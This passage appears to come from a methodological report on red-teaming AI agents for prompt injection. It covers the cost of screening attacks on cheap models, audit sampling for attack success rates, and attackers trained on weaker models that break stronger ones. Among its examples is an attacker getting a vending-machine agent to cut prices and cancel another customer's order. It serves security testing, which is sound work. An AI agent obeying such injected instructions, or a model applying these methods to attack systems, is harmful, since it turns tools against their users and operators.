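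*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), a study of chat models, gives more direct evidence on whether the order of difficulty carries over between models. It ranked harmful requests by how many attempts each one took to succeed, and the rankings for most pairs of models had correlations of 0.6–0.8. If difficulty on the two models follows a joint normal distribution, a tester who kept the easiest fifth of requests on one model would keep between half and two-thirds of the easiest fifth on the other. Screening on a cheap model would then be useful but would miss many of the requests that succeed most easily on the stronger one. But the study ranked the requests rather than the wording of the attacks, and wording may transfer differently.

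### What could the AgentDojo results add?

To test this on prompt injections, researchers need results for many attacks on many models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AgentDojo* is a public table of 1,081 items and 29 agents, with 74% of the cells filled. The lab reports average scores but provides no fitted IRT model, and fitting one will raise several problems.

The 29 agents use only 22 different models, all now old. The other seven agents are repeats of these models with an added defence, such as GPT-4o with an injection detector. Counting them as separate models would make the sample look bigger than it is.

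Some of the items are ordinary tasks with no injection, so a single dimension might largely reflect how good the agents are at office work. The meaning of a "correct" result is also unclear when there is an injection. It probably doesn't mean that the agent resisted, because adding the detector lowered GPT-4o's average from 0.445 to 0.17. Also, in one item the injection asks for a long series of actions that weak agents would often fail to finish, yet no agent got a "correct" result. A researcher would have to go back to the logs and record separately whether the attacker's goal was achieved and whether the agent completed the user's task.

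Twenty-two models are also too few to reliably estimate two numbers for each of about a thousand items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their much larger set of models in half and fitted each half separately. The 25 items that looked most discriminating in one half kept only 28% of that discrimination in the other half on one benchmark and 38% on another. Adding statistical assumptions that discourage extreme values raised these figures to 68% and 76%. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, warn that AI benchmark data often differs from the human test data for which standard IRT methods were designed.

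A simpler use of the table may be better. It includes several small models and larger ones from the same families, such as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Opus, and Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro. Once the attack outcomes are clear, researchers could check whether results on each small model predict results on its larger counterpart better than they predict results on a model from another family with a similar success rate. That would test the family effect directly without new runs, although only for old models.

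Any such comparison also needs a judge that is equally accurate on both models. Suppose attacks succeed 10% of the time on each model, and the judge detects 80% of those successes. Suppose it also wrongly counts some failed attacks as successes: 2% on the target, but 10% on the screening model, whose muddled replies are harder to read. The measured success rates will then be 9.8% on the target and 17% on the screening model, which will look much more vulnerable even though it isn't. Using a program to check the agent's tool calls largely avoids this problem.

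### When does a panel help?

Suppose two screening models each keep 60% of the attacks that work on the target. If a tester promotes every attack that works on at least one of them, the pair loses only the attacks that both models miss. If their misses are independent, that is 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the working attacks, so the pair keeps 84%. If they miss the same attacks, the pair keeps 60%, the same as one model alone.

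Real models will probably fall between these extremes. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the panel keeps 72%. The relevant correlation is the one among attacks that work on the target, since two models may agree on most of a pool simply because most of its attacks fail on every model.

The promotion rule matters as much as the models. Suppose a pool has 1,000 candidates, of which 50 work on the target, and each screening model also passes 20% of the 950 that don't. If the models' results are independent within each group, the rules compare as follows:

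| Promotion rule | Working attacks kept | Other attacks promoted | Runs on target | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on one chosen model | 30 (60%) | 190 | 220 | 14% |
| Success on either model | 42 (84%) | 342 | 384 | 11% |
| Success on both models | 18 (36%) | 38 | 56 | 32% |

Promoting an attack that succeeds on any screening model suits a tester who wants to find as many working attacks as possible and can run more attacks on the target. Requiring the screening models to agree suits a tester who needs a few good examples quickly, but it favours attacks that work on many models and discards attacks that exploit a weakness found only in the target's model family. Averaging scores across a panel, as Bazinska and colleagues did to choose their 210 attacks, has a similar bias.

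Adding a second screening model can also mean many more runs on the stronger model for few extra working attacks. In TRAP, screening with Claude Sonnet 3.7 alone would send 128 attacks to GPT-5 and keep 72 of the 80 that work. Adding DeepSeek-R1 and sending every attack that succeeds on either model would send at least 273, the number that succeed on DeepSeek-R1 alone. The tester would run at least 145 more attacks on GPT-5 to find at most eight more that work. A second model with a lower success rate but different weaknesses could be a better partner, so testers should use the pilot to count how many of the working attacks missed by the first model each candidate would catch.

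## When does a cheap screen pay, and what does it miss?

A cheap screen lowers the cost per working attack found if the share of working attacks it keeps is larger than the share of the full budget it uses. This condition is easy to meet, and a screen can meet it while discarding many of the attacks the testers wanted to find. Missing those attacks also makes the target look safer than it is, unless testers go back and run some of the rejected candidates.

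### The break-even rule

Let one unit of cost be the cost of fully testing one candidate on the target model. If testers have *N* candidates and a share *b* of them work, testing them all costs *N* and finds *bN* working attacks, an average of 1/*b* per working attack.

Testers who screen first pay *r* per candidate, where *r* is the cost of the screen relative to a full target test. They then run the full test on the share *q* that the screen promotes. If the screen's sensitivity is *Se*, they find *Se* × *bN* working attacks, and each one costs

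(*r* + *q*) / (*Se* × *b*).

This is less than 1/*b* only if

*r* + *q* < *Se*.

The base rate *b* cancels out, so the rule is the same whether one candidate in ten works or one in a thousand. A screen that promotes candidates at random keeps the same share of the working attacks as of the others, so its *Se* equals its *q* and it never pays, however cheap it is.

Suppose testers have 10,000 candidate attacks, of which 100 work on the target. The screen costs 5% as much as a target test (*r* = 0.05) and promotes 2,000 candidates (*q* = 0.2), including 60 of the 100 that work (*Se* = 0.6).

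| | Test everything | Screen first |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates tested on the target | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Cost of the screen, in target tests | 0 | 500 |
| Total cost, in target tests | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| Working attacks found | 100 | 60 |
| Cost per working attack found | 100 | 42 |

The total falls by 75%, but the cost per attack falls by only 58% because the screen loses 40 working attacks.

At the list prices given earlier, an *r* of 0.05 would pay for four runs on Claude Haiku 5.5 for every run on Claude Fable 5.2. With *r* = 0.2, which matches the fivefold price gap between OpenAI's large and small models in June 2026, each attack would cost as much as 67 target tests. Even a free screen would only lower that to 33. If the screen promoted only 1,000 candidates and kept the same 60 attacks, each would cost 25, even with *r* at 0.05. Once a screen is cheap, testers gain more by making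 it more selective than by finding a cheaper model.

The TRAP results of Korgul and colleagues show the same limit. Screening attacks on DeepSeek-R1 before GPT-5 (*Se* about 0.89, *q* about 0.43) would cut the cost per attack found by only about half, even if the screening were free.

### What the cost per attack leaves out

The number of runs on the stronger model per working attack is a poor way to choose between screens, because it ignores the working attacks they miss. In TRAP, screening on Llama 4 Maverick or on Claude Sonnet 3.7 would take almost the same number of GPT-5 runs per working attack (about 1.8, not counting the screening itself), but Maverick would miss more than twice as many working attacks.

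Testers can instead calculate the cost of finding the attacks that the screen misses. In the example, at $1 per target test, testing everything costs $7,500 more than screening and finds 40 more attacks, or about $188 for each extra attack. A developer who would pay that much to learn of one more working attack should skip the screen.

Testers could also use the savings to screen new candidates. The budget for the 7,500 target tests they skip would let them screen another 30,000 candidates, which should yield 180 more working attacks if the new candidates are as good as the old ones. That is far more than the 40 lost, but the new attacks will be of the kinds that the screen already lets through. If the screening model can't carry out multi-step thefts, for example, a larger pool won't help testers find them.

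New candidates also cost something to write. If each one costs *g*, measured in target tests, every attack that the screen loses wastes part of that money, and the rule becomes

*r* + *q* < *Se* − *g*(1 − *Se*).

In the example, screening stops saving money when the cost of generating a candidate, *g*, reaches about $0.88. A program that combines known techniques can probably generate candidates for much less. Ten minutes of an expert's time per candidate costs far more than a $1 run, so it makes little sense to discard an expert's candidates based on a weak screen.

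### Spending the budget in several rounds

Testers can narrow the candidates over several rounds instead of deciding after one screen. In successive halving, they give every candidate a short test, drop the worst half, give the rest a longer test, and repeat until only a few remain. *AdaEva* (2026) uses this method to evaluate algorithms that language models write, and lets the user set the length of the first test and the fraction of candidates to keep.

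Suppose testers have 1,000 attack texts and 32 scenarios. They try all the texts in two scenarios, the best 500 in four, the best 250 in eight, the best 125 in 16 and the best 63 in all 32. If they reuse the earlier results, this takes about 6,000 runs instead of 32,000.

Several recent studies use successive halving in model evaluation. *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (2026) picks the best program for running an agent by keeping 30 candidates after 30 test items, 15 after 60, 8 after 120 and one after 300. For a pool of 100 candidates, this schedule would need 6,240 item runs instead of 30,000, or 79% fewer. For comparison, the paper also includes a method closer to staged red-teaming. This method tries each candidate on 20% of the items and fully tests only about the top quarter. If the early results count towards the full test, it needs about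 40% of the runs required to test every candidate fully, so by the break-even rule it is worth using only if it keeps more than 40% of the good candidates.

Those savings don't show that the best candidate survives. *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations* (2026) tested this on a different problem, choosing among several small add-on modules for a language model. In 100 replays of stored results at each budget, successive halving did about as well as testing every module equally, with substantially fewer evaluations.

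Red teams should be careful with this method because it is designed to find the best candidate, but they often want every attack that works. If 700 of 1,000 attacks work, the first round still discards at least 200 of them. When few attacks work, most candidates score zero in the first round, and which of those stay is random. An attack that works in a quarter of scenarios has a 56% chance of failing in both of the first two. A fixed pass mark, like the ones in FAR.AI's funnel, at least never drops a candidate just because others did better, but testers can't know the total cost in advance.

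Testers with a fixed library of attacks can also use past results as an almost free screen. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) tested this with 30 chat jailbreaks and a limit of five attempts per harmful request. On GPT-5.2, trying attacks in order of past success rate worked on the first attempt for 36% of requests and within five attempts for 77%. Having GPT-4o adjust the order for each request raised these figures only to 39% and 79%. But when the target had a defence designed to reconstruct the user's intent, the same adjustment raised first-attempt success by 19 percentage points. Past results are therefore a good guide only while the target's defences stay the same.

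Stopping runs early can also save money. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that one pass of SWE-bench Multimodal, a coding benchmark, costs more than $2,200 with the most expensive of three models. Its method predicts from the first steps of a run whether the agent will succeed, and stops the run when confidence in the prediction is high enough. On three benchmarks of ordinary tasks, this kept the agents' scores and ranking close to those from full runs. Early stopping may work less well for injections, because an agent can behave normally for many steps before it reads one.

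### How a screen distorts the attack success rate

The 10,000-candidate example contains three different attack success rates. The true rate is 1% (100 of 10,000). Among the promoted candidates, it is 3% (60 of 2,000). If testers count every rejected candidate as a failure, they get 0.6% (60 of 10,000).

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) treats an attack success rate (ASR) as an estimate of a quantity that depends on a threat model, which specifies a distribution of attacks. Screening changes that distribution, so the 3% is correct for attacks that pass this screen but can't be compared with another model's ASR on an unscreened pool.

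The 0.6% figure can also mislead in a comparison, even though it covers the whole pool. Suppose two targets both have a true ASR of 1%, and the screen keeps 60% of the attacks that work on the first but only 30% of those that work on the second. Testers who count rejections as failures will report 0.6% and 0.3%. The second target will look twice as secure only because the screen rejected more of the attacks that work on it.

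### Auditing the rejected candidates

Testers can correct the estimate by running an audit sample, a random selection of the rejected candidates, on the target. If they audit 400 of the 8,000, each rejected candidate has a 1 in 20 chance of selection, so each success they find stands for 20. In general, they weight each success by the inverse of its chance of being tested:

ASR = (1/*N*) × Σ *y*ᵢ/*π*ᵢ.

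The sum includes every candidate the testers ran on the target. *y*ᵢ is 1 if the attack worked and 0 if it failed, and *π*ᵢ is the chance that the testers would run it. They run every promoted candidate, so those have *π* = 1, while audited ones have *π* = 0.05. With the expected two successes in the audit, the estimate is (60 + 2 × 20)/10,000, or 1%.

The audit raises the total cost from 2,500 to 2,900, which is still 71% less than testing everything. Its weakness is that so much depends on a handful of successes:

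| Successes in the audit | Chance of this result | Estimated missed attacks | Estimated ASR | Estimated sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 0 | 0.6% | 100% |
| 1 | 27% | 20 | 0.8% | 75% |
| 2 | 28% | 40 | 1.0% | 60% |
| 3 | 19% | 60 | 1.2% | 50% |
| 4 | 9% | 80 | 1.4% | 43% |

Even if testers find exactly two successes, their estimate that the screen missed about 40 attacks is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to about 140, which puts the ASR between 0.65% and 2% and the screen's sensitivity between 30% and 92%.

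Even if none of the 400 rejected candidates in an audit succeeds, the rule of three means that up to 3/400 of all rejected candidates could still work, at 95% confidence. That would be 60 missed attacks, as many as the screen found. Testers should report that upper limit instead of a sensitivity of 100%.

A larger audit narrows the interval for missed attacks, but slowly. If testers ran 1,600 rejected candidates and found the expected eight successes, the interval would shrink to about 20–75, and the total cost would rise to 4,100.

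Testers can get a more precise estimate from the same number of runs by auditing the most likely misses at a higher rate. Suppose 1,000 of the rejected candidates only just failed the screen, and these include 30 of the 40 missed attacks. Testers could run 200 of these near misses, each with a weight of 5, and 200 of the other 7,000, each with a weight of 35. The standard error of the estimate would fall from about 27 missed attacks to about 21. Testers can set these rates using the results in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025), where the best chance of selection is proportional to the square root of the expected squared error of the cheap result, up to a limit of 1. Every rejected candidate must keep some chance of selection, because weighting cannot correct for a group that testers never sample.

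Weighting also multiplies the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly counts 1% of failures as successes, an audit of 400 will contain about four false successes, twice the expected number of real ones. With a weight of 20, these would add about 80 to the estimated number of missed attacks. A person should therefore check every success the judge reports in the audit, which takes little time because there are few.

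### The same problem in medical screening

Medical statisticians call this problem verification bias. Doctors usually send only patients with a positive screening result for the definitive test, such as a biopsy, so they seldom learn which negative results were wrong.

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example with 500 patients. A scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, of whom 75 have a biopsy and 50 are found to have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those have cancer. Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan found 50 of 55 cancers, an apparent sensitivity of 91%.

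*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains the usual correction, by Begg and Greenes, which applies the cancer rates among tested patients to untested patients with the same scan result. Two-thirds of the 100 patients with abnormal scans, or about 67, should have cancer, as should one-eighth of the 400 with normal scans, or 50. The scan therefore found about 67 of 117 cancers, a real sensitivity of about 57%.

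A red team can make the same mistake with the audit in the 10,000-candidate example. If it pools all 2,400 target tests without weighting them, the screen appears to have caught 60 of 62 working attacks, or 97%, when it caught only 60%. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found this mistake, known as verification bias, in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

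The correction assumes that only the screening result affects who gets the definitive test. This assumption often fails in medicine, because a doctor may order a biopsy after a normal scan if the patient has other symptoms. Red teams can avoid the problem by choosing the audit sample at random from the rejected attacks. If they pick the ones that look promising instead, they may find more working attacks, but they can't treat that sample as representative of the rest.

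Random selection doesn't solve the problem of small numbers. In the cancer example, finding one false negative instead of two would raise the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%. Cronin and Vickers also simulated 5,000 patients, with 10% verified, and corrected a measure of overall accuracy whose true value was 0.75. In five repeats, the corrected value ranged from 0.55 to 0.85. Over 2,000 repeats, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 77% of the time. They also describe a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because it found no false negatives, when a single one would have lowered the figure to 70%.

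### Can a screen make the ASR cheaper to measure?

In the 10,000-candidate example, the screened design measures the ASR less precisely than random testing for the same money. Screening and auditing cost as much as 2,900 target tests and, with two successes in the audit, give an interval of 0.65–2%. If testers instead ran 2,900 randomly chosen candidates on the target with no screen, they would expect 29 successes, about half as many working attacks, and an interval of roughly 0.7–1.4%. The screened estimate is less precise because that design runs most of its target tests on a fifth of the pool.

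Prediction-powered inference uses the screen's results more efficiently to estimate the ASR. Testers average the screen's results over the whole pool, then also run a small random sample of the pool on the target to measure how far off that average is. In the example, the screen passes 20% of all candidates. In a random sample of 400 candidates, about 80 pass the screen and 4 work on the target, so the screen overstates the ASR by 19 percentage points. Subtracting those 19 points from 20% gives an estimated ASR of 1%.

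This simple version gives the right result on average, but its standard error is about 2 percentage points, compared with 0.5 for the 400 target results alone. A later version of the method, PPI++, gives the screening results less weight when they predict the target results poorly. Here the best weight is about 0.025, so the testers would barely use the screen.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show how much testers can gain. If *ρ* is the correlation between the cheap and the costly results, the method is worth at most 1/(1 − *ρ*²) times as many costly results. In Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, the same limit appears as a saving, with *ρ*² as the share of costly results that testers can do without. For pass/fail results,

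*ρ*² = [*b* / (1 − *b*)] × (*Se* − *q*)² / [*q*(1 − *q*)].

In the example this is (0.01/0.99) × 0.4²/(0.2 × 0.8), or about 0.01. The screen that cuts the cost of finding an attack by 58% would save about 1% of the target tests needed to measure the ASR, before counting its own cost. The saving is small because working attacks are rare, so nearly all the candidates that pass the screen still fail on the target. A screen that kept 90 of the 100 working attacks and promoted only 500 candidates would save about 15%.

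How often the two models agree is a poor guide to whether screening helps. In the example, they agree on 80% of candidates, but a useless screen that rejected every candidate would agree with the target on 99%. Dorner and colleagues prove that even very high agreement doesn't guarantee any saving.

Studies of model evaluation report larger savings, mostly for comparing the quality of chat answers, where neither outcome is rare:

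- Zhou and colleagues needed up to 12.2% fewer human ratings when they added ratings from an existing model, and up to 24.8% fewer after training that model on human ratings.
- Dorner and colleagues prove that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, the gain is at most equivalent to doubling the number of costly results. In their own tests it usually stayed below that.
- Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1, with a small model as the cheap judge and ten verdicts from a larger one as the costly judge. Their best method needed only about 40% of the usual budget for the same precision.

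The last result beats the twofold limit, which assumes that testers choose which costly results to collect uniformly at random. Angelopoulos and colleagues collected them more often where the cheap judge was unsure, and that judge was probably accurate enough that the limit would not have applied anyway. They had also learned the best settings from comparisons of other models, and the gain was smaller when they had to learn them from the first 200 examples.

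Angelopoulos and colleagues also derive when a cheap result is worth buying at all. If testers first convert the screen's results into realistic chances of success (here 3% for promoted candidates and 0.5% for rejected ones) and choose target tests uniformly at random, their condition becomes

*ρ*² > *r* / (1 + *r*).

With *r* = 0.05, *ρ*² would have to exceed 0.048, nearly five times its value in the example. An evaluator who wants only the ASR should skip this screen and test a random sample on the target. A better screen can exceed that threshold. In TRAP, *ρ*² is about 0.44 when Claude Sonnet 3.7 is the screen for GPT-5. At the same *r*, and with enough candidates, the best plan would be to run about a quarter of them on GPT-5. This would cost about 19% less than using GPT-5 alone for the same precision.

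Testers should fix the sampling plan before they see the target's results. Most of these methods assume that earlier results don't affect which cases get a costly test, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026). If a team sees one type of attack succeed and then audits more of that type, it needs one of the newer methods that allow for such choices. Otherwise, its estimate may be wrong even if every test was sound.

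## Can an attacker be trained on easier models and then used on stronger ones?

Several studies from 2026 describe attackers that practised on easier models and then broke stronger ones, though the choice of easier models matters a great deal. "Attacker" here means whatever writes the attacks, such as a trained language model or a model with a library of strategies. The transfer tests described earlier reused fixed texts, but an attacker can write new ones for each target, so it may succeed where all its old texts fail.

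Suppose an attacker knows 20 techniques, of which two work on a new target. A fixed text that uses one of the 20, chosen at random, has a 10% chance of working. If the attacker tries ten different techniques, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (10/20) × (9/19) = 76%.

An attacker that also learns from the target's replies should do even better. But if all ten attempts reword the same technique, the chance that at least one succeeds stays close to 10%.

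In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained one attacker against nine models, then replayed the attacks it had found for each model on the other eight. The attacks often worked on only some of the models, even though the same attacker had written them all.

### Why does a robust target teach an attacker nothing at first?

Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to write injections. For each scenario, the attacker writes a group of *K* injections, and each earns a reward of 1 if it works and 0 if it fails. Training then makes the attacker more likely to write injections like those that scored above the group's average. If all of them fail, none scores above the average, so the attacker learns nothing from that group.

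If each injection has an independent chance *s* of working, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures is

1 − (1 − *s*)^*K* − *s*^*K*.

With ten injections per group, nearly every group is useful when *s* = 50%, but only about one in a thousand is when *s* = 0.01%. Yin and colleagues call this shortage the cold-start problem. The attacker they trained directly against GPT-5.6 Luna or GPT-5.6 Terra still had a 0% success rate at the end of training.

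Their solution is a curriculum, a sequence of increasingly robust target models. Only the target changes between stages. The tasks, the training data, the attacker's instructions and the learning algorithm, taken from *PISmith* (2026), stay the same. The early stages are therefore easier only because their target models are easier to attack.

Before each stage, the researchers freeze the attacker and test it on possible next targets, then choose the most robust one it can already break occasionally. The table shows the results on AgentDyn, a benchmark with 560 injection tests in shopping, GitHub and daily-life tasks. The first figure in each cell is the share of single injections that worked, and the second is the share of tests in which at least one of ten injections worked.

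| Models the attacker trained on, in order | Success on GPT-5.6 Luna | Success on GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| The target only | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Luna | 0.4% / 1.4% | – |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna | 66.3% / 87.5% | – |
| GPT-5-nano, Terra | – | 0.9% / 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | 69.6% / 93.8% | 18.3% / 45.0% |

GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-nano are both small, cheap models, but only GPT-5-nano was useful for training an attacker to use against Luna. The attacker trained on GPT-4o-mini did well against that model, apparently by learning tactics that Luna resists. In the one example that Yin and colleagues print, this attacker tells the agent to abandon the user's task, while the attacker trained on GPT-5-nano presents its own goal as part of that task. This contrast fits the results, but a single example can't show that it fully explains them.

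Before training the attacker on Terra, the researchers tested two versions of it against Terra, ten times on each of 180 training tasks. The version trained only on GPT-5-nano failed in all 1,800 attempts, though its true success rate could still be as high as about 0.17%. The version trained further on Luna succeeded in 1.9% of attempts, spread over about 11 tasks. Those few successes gave it enough to learn from, and it eventually broke Terra in 45% of the full benchmark's tests.

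This test decides which attackers, rather than which attacks, move on to the expensive model. It requires some runs on that model, but far fewer than a training stage in which the attacker never starts learning.

Testers can also reward the attacker for partial progress. Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, score how far an agent gets along a known series of tool calls that leads to the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, their attacker succeeded 77.1% of the time, compared with 58.3% for the best automated alternative. Partial credit probably can't solve the cold-start problem on a target that ignores every injection, because every attack would still score zero.

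### How did the trained attacker do on models it had never met?

Yin and colleagues used the attacker from the Terra stage on other models without further training. For comparison, they ran AgentDyn's standard static attack, a generic template, once per test.

| Target | Static attack, one attempt | Trained attacker, one attempt | Trained attacker, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0% | 71.4% | 95.4% |
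| Qwen3.6-27B with the SecOPD defence | 3.6% | 49.0% | 87.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 21.4% | 47.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 0% | 14.2% | 35.5% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 7.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0% | 6.6% | 21.8% |

The untrained version of the same attacker also wrote a new injection for every scenario but almost never succeeded, so the trained attacker's success came from its training.

However, the attacker did not adapt to these targets. It received the same instructions for every model and wrote its ten injections without seeing any replies, so a tester could have generated them in advance and run them as a static set. The zeros in the table show that one generic template is a poor test, but not that every fixed text would fail.

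Most of the six targets are also small or fast models. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most robust model in its family, the same attacker succeeded in 2.9% of single attempts, and it succeeded within ten attempts on 7.3% of tests. That is enough to start another training stage under the researchers' rule, but they didn't have the budget for one.

An extra training stage on Muse Spark 1.2 raised the attacker's success rate within ten attempts on that model from 35.5% to 82.3%. Its success rate also rose on the newer Muse Spark 1.3, which it had not trained on, from 22.0% to 73.9%.

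### Can an attacker carry over a list of strategies instead?

PIMiner, the system in *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026), stores what it learns in readable files and never changes the attacking model's weights. Its strategy library starts empty. For each scenario, one model picks up to three relevant strategies, and another writes an injection, checks the result and revises it, up to ten times. Afterwards, a third model reviews the results, adds new strategies, widens the scope of those that worked in new situations and records where others failed.

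Wang and colleagues built the library on GPT-5-nano, GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using 20 scenarios from AgentDojo and 20 from the Arena. They then tested PIMiner on different scenarios from the same two sources. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the attacks. The table shows the number of scenarios in which PIMiner succeeded within ten attempts.

| Target | Used to build the library? | Arena (21 scenarios) | AgentDojo (30 scenarios) |
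|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 16 (76.2%) | 26 (86.7%) |
| GPT-5.1 | No | 13 (61.9%) | 16 (53.3%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 9 (42.9%) | 12 (40.0%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 1 (4.8%) | 1 (3.3%) |

PIMiner broke Gemini twice as often as it broke Sonnet, although it had practised on Sonnet and not on Gemini. The target's robustness evidently mattered more than whether PIMiner had practised on it. The samples are small, but the gap is similar on both benchmarks. Practising on Haiku and Sonnet also helped little against Opus, a larger model in the same family.

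Wang and colleagues point out that PIMiner's first attempts on Sonnet succeeded in 28.6% of Arena scenarios, while only 1.0% of human attempts in the competition succeeded. This comparison overstates PIMiner's advantage because the human figure includes every failed attempt and PIMiner had already practised on 20 scenarios from the same competition.

Some of the library seems to be reusable. When the researchers gave it to a different attacking model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate against GPT-4o-mini rose from 14% to 52%. Building the library took about $20 in fees for querying the targets, excluding the cost of running Claude Opus 4.7 as the attacker, which the researchers covered with a subscription.

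### What did OpenAI's GPT-Red achieve?

OpenAI trained an attacker called GPT-Red through self-play, in which the attacker and the models it attacks learn at the same time. The attacker gets a reward when a valid injection succeeds, and the defending models get one when they resist the injection and finish the user's task. As the defenders improve, the attacker has to find new attacks, so its training gets harder without anyone choosing a sequence of targets.

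Wallace and colleagues started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on one of its main models. In self-play with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training it against many defenders with different weaknesses taught it to probe each one.

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports a test on an internal copy of the Arena with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for humans. The scenarios were new to GPT-Red, but the target came from the same GPT-5 series as the models it had trained against. The test is therefore better evidence of transfer to new situations than of transfer to other developers' models.

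The 13% human success rate against GPT-5.1 is probably an average over individual attacks, while GPT-Red could test and revise its attack on the target before submitting it. In the original competition, people eventually broke even Claude Opus 4.5 in 35% of scenarios, so it is unlikely that they broke GPT-5.1 in only 13%.

OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a real AI agent that runs a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red first practised on a simulation that closely matched the real agent, then sent its attacks to the live agent. It achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordering a new item worth over $100 and offering it for $0.50, and cancelling another customer's order. This test was staged by using a cheaper environment first, rather than a cheaper model. One success doesn't show how accurate a simulation has to be, and most outside attackers would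 have to build their own simulation.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's *direct* injections. On OpenAI's hardest direct-injection benchmark, it fails a sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. For indirect injections, the main subject here, Wallace and colleagues report that fewer than 4% of attempts succeed in the Arena copy.

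These figures measure resistance to an attacker that helped train the model. Yin and colleagues' much smaller attacker, which was trained separately, succeeded in 93.8% of tests against GPT-5.6 Luna and 45.0% against Terra. The two teams used different scenarios and mostly different members of the GPT-5.6 family, so the rates aren't directly comparable. Still, a low failure rate against one attacker is not good evidence of a low rate against all attackers.

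### Do stronger attackers break models that look robust?

Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* by changing the attacking model while keeping the method the same. Their attacker is a group of 16 agents in eight teams. The agents try injections, share notes and build on each other's best attempts. In each of 100 scenarios, they have at most 320 attempts to make the target call a tool unrelated to the user's request.

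The table shows how many of the 100 scenarios each attacker broke within the first 150 attempts.

| Target | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking | Gemini 3.7 Flash attacking | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking | Gemini 4 Argon attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94 | 93 | 97 | 99 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83 | 87 | 89 | 97 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24 | 23 | 27 | 66 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 |

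The three Flash models found no successful attacks on Argon in up to 15,000 attempts each. With Argon as the attacker, attacks succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34 within the full 320. The Flash models' failure therefore reflected their limits as attackers as much as Argon's strength as a target.

The DeepSeek row shows the opposite problem, because every attacker broke that model nearly every time. A tester comparing attackers on it would see little difference between Gemini 3.6 Flash and Argon. Very weak targets are therefore poor for choosing an attacker, as GPT-4o-mini was for training one.

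Kurakin and colleagues also tested whether a library of strategies gathered on an older Gemini model helps against Gemini 3.8 Flash. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the attacker, the library raised the number of scenarios broken from 9 to 27. Argon, the stronger attacker, broke about 65 with or without it. Both attackers did better when they started with an empty library and added to it after each success on the current target. Gemini 3.8 Flash then broke 39 scenarios, and Argon broke 95.

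The attacks had harmless goals, and the researchers switched off the defences that Google normally runs outside its Gemini models. The results therefore measure whether the models follow instructions from the wrong source, not how often an attacker could steal data from a finished Google product.

### What does this mean for a screen built from static attacks?

A target may still be unsafe even if almost no static attacks pass the screen. Kurakin and colleagues note that attacks replayed from the Arena now succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models, yet their swarm broke the most robust of those models in a third of scenarios. The goals and conditions differed, which may explain part of that gap. But the static template's zeros in the *Climbing the Hill* results, where both attacks faced the same tests, also suggest that static attacks can miss weaknesses.

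When a fixed text fails the screen, testers learn that its wording failed on the cheap model, but much less about the technique behind it. A better design uses the cheap model to find promising techniques and give the attacker practice, and reserves part of the budget for new attempts on the target.

That need not be expensive. PIMiner's ten attempts in each of 51 scenarios come to at most 510 runs per target, or $510 at the earlier example price of $1 per run on a frontier model, plus the cost of the attacking model. A search as large as the swarm's could take 32,000 attempts for 100 scenarios, so it makes more sense as a final test of a few important scenarios.

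Testers also need a practice model of the right difficulty. It should resist attacks often enough for the attacker to learn something, and attackers trained on it should succeed at least occasionally against the target. Testers can check for those successes with a small pilot on the target before paying for more training.

### Why can more working attacks be less useful?

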